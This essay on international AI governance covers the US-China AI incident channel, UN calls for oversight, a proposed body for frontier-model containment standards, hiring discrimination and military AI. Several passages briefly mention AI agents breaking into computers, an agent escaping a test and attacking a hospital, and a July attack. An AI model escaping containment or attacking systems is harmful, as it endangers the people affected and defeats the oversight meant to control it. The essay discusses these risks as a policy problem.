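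In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to "AI". President Trump uses the new term to mean AI, so the disagreement is mostly about wording. The more serious problem is that officials can't tell from either term which incidents to report.

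Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules that make companies report such incidents to them. The channel treats each state as a single actor, but the US government can't warn the Chinese government about an incident that only a company knows about. California generally gives developers up to 15 days to report critical incidents, which is too long for a warning about an attack in progress.

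By 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's report of his account mentions neither an alert threshold nor a first session of the talks.

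Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. China wants the UN to have the central role. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A September 2025 petition had asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

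### Frontier models, hiring and weapons

A common body would help most with the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, because an agent that escapes from a test in one country can attack a hospital in another. The Standard reports that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so pooling existing expertise would help them.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists proposed an international body to oversee advanced AI, with a fairly narrow role. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the EU AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That is doubtful for an attack like the one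 in July, because the Act's exemptions for research and testing may well have covered it.

The membership problem is also smaller for AI than for climate policy. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, so a strict agreement between the two could cover most frontier development. But other countries would have to live with rules they had no part in writing, and the American government currently doesn't want such rules.

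Countries outside the two could act first by making access to their markets conditional on meeting common standards, an incentive that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests. The leaders who called for binding measures in September represent more than 20 countries, which might be enough to influence companies that want to sell there. But a company could still run a dangerous internal test of a model it didn't plan to sell.

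A single international institution would help much less with discrimination in hiring. Suppose employers in Paris, Lagos and Seoul all use the same model to rank applicants, and it marks people down for gaps in their careers. Whether this is unlawful depends on which groups each country protects and how its courts treat indirect discrimination. A rejected applicant needs a local court or regulator with the power to inspect the employer's records. A world body would struggle to write one rule for all three countries, and couldn't easily hear the complaints.

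International cooperation can still help, because the three employers share a model. If the French regulator finds the fault, its counterparts in Nigeria and South Korea should hear about it. They need a common testing method and a way to exchange results, which a network of regulators could provide. The Council of Europe's approach, which combines common principles with national enforcement, also fits this problem well.

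Military use of AI crosses borders, so no country can deal with it alone. But it would be a mistake to have the same body govern both military AI and civilian frontier models. Governments are very unlikely to show foreign inspectors the software in their weapons, and a treaty that required this would probably lose the countries that matter most. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal to split military AI into separate agreements, such as ones on testing standards and limits on use, so that powerful states could accept some without accepting all of them.

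Bessent described a small step of this kind in November. Its scope is unclear because he spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision but also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major" military actions. Compliance would be very hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell by looking at one whether an officer will weigh up the target or have ten seconds to approve the software's recommendation. Armies also have a strong incentive to shorten that time when they expect an opponent to be faster.

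### A narrower remit

AI is too varied for one body to apply the same set of duties to all of it, but that doesn't rule out a body that deals with a defined part. Cihon and colleagues respond similarly to the claim that AI is too varied to regulate as a whole, calling it important but not entirely convincing. They point out that many countries have ministries for "environment" and "energy", which are also hard to define.

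A government can settle disputes about where a ministry's remit ends, but states have no such authority above them. Cihon and colleagues themselves cite environmental policy as an example of fragmented international governance. They argue more convincingly that a body could take on a few connected issues, such as high-risk applications, or control an input such as computing power.

Some successful international bodies began with a specific problem. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former chief of staff at the OECD, gives two examples. Governments created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. An AI body could likewise start with containment standards and incident reports for the most capable models, and leave the use of AI in hiring and weapons to other institutions.

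A narrow mandate can also take attention away from whatever it leaves out. IPS Journal complains that the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI left out the effects on jobs and society because the Council's mandate is peace and security. Adding employment to that mandate would make little sense, but governments have limited expertise and money. If they send most of both to a new agency for frontier models, the regulators who handle hiring complaints may be left with little.
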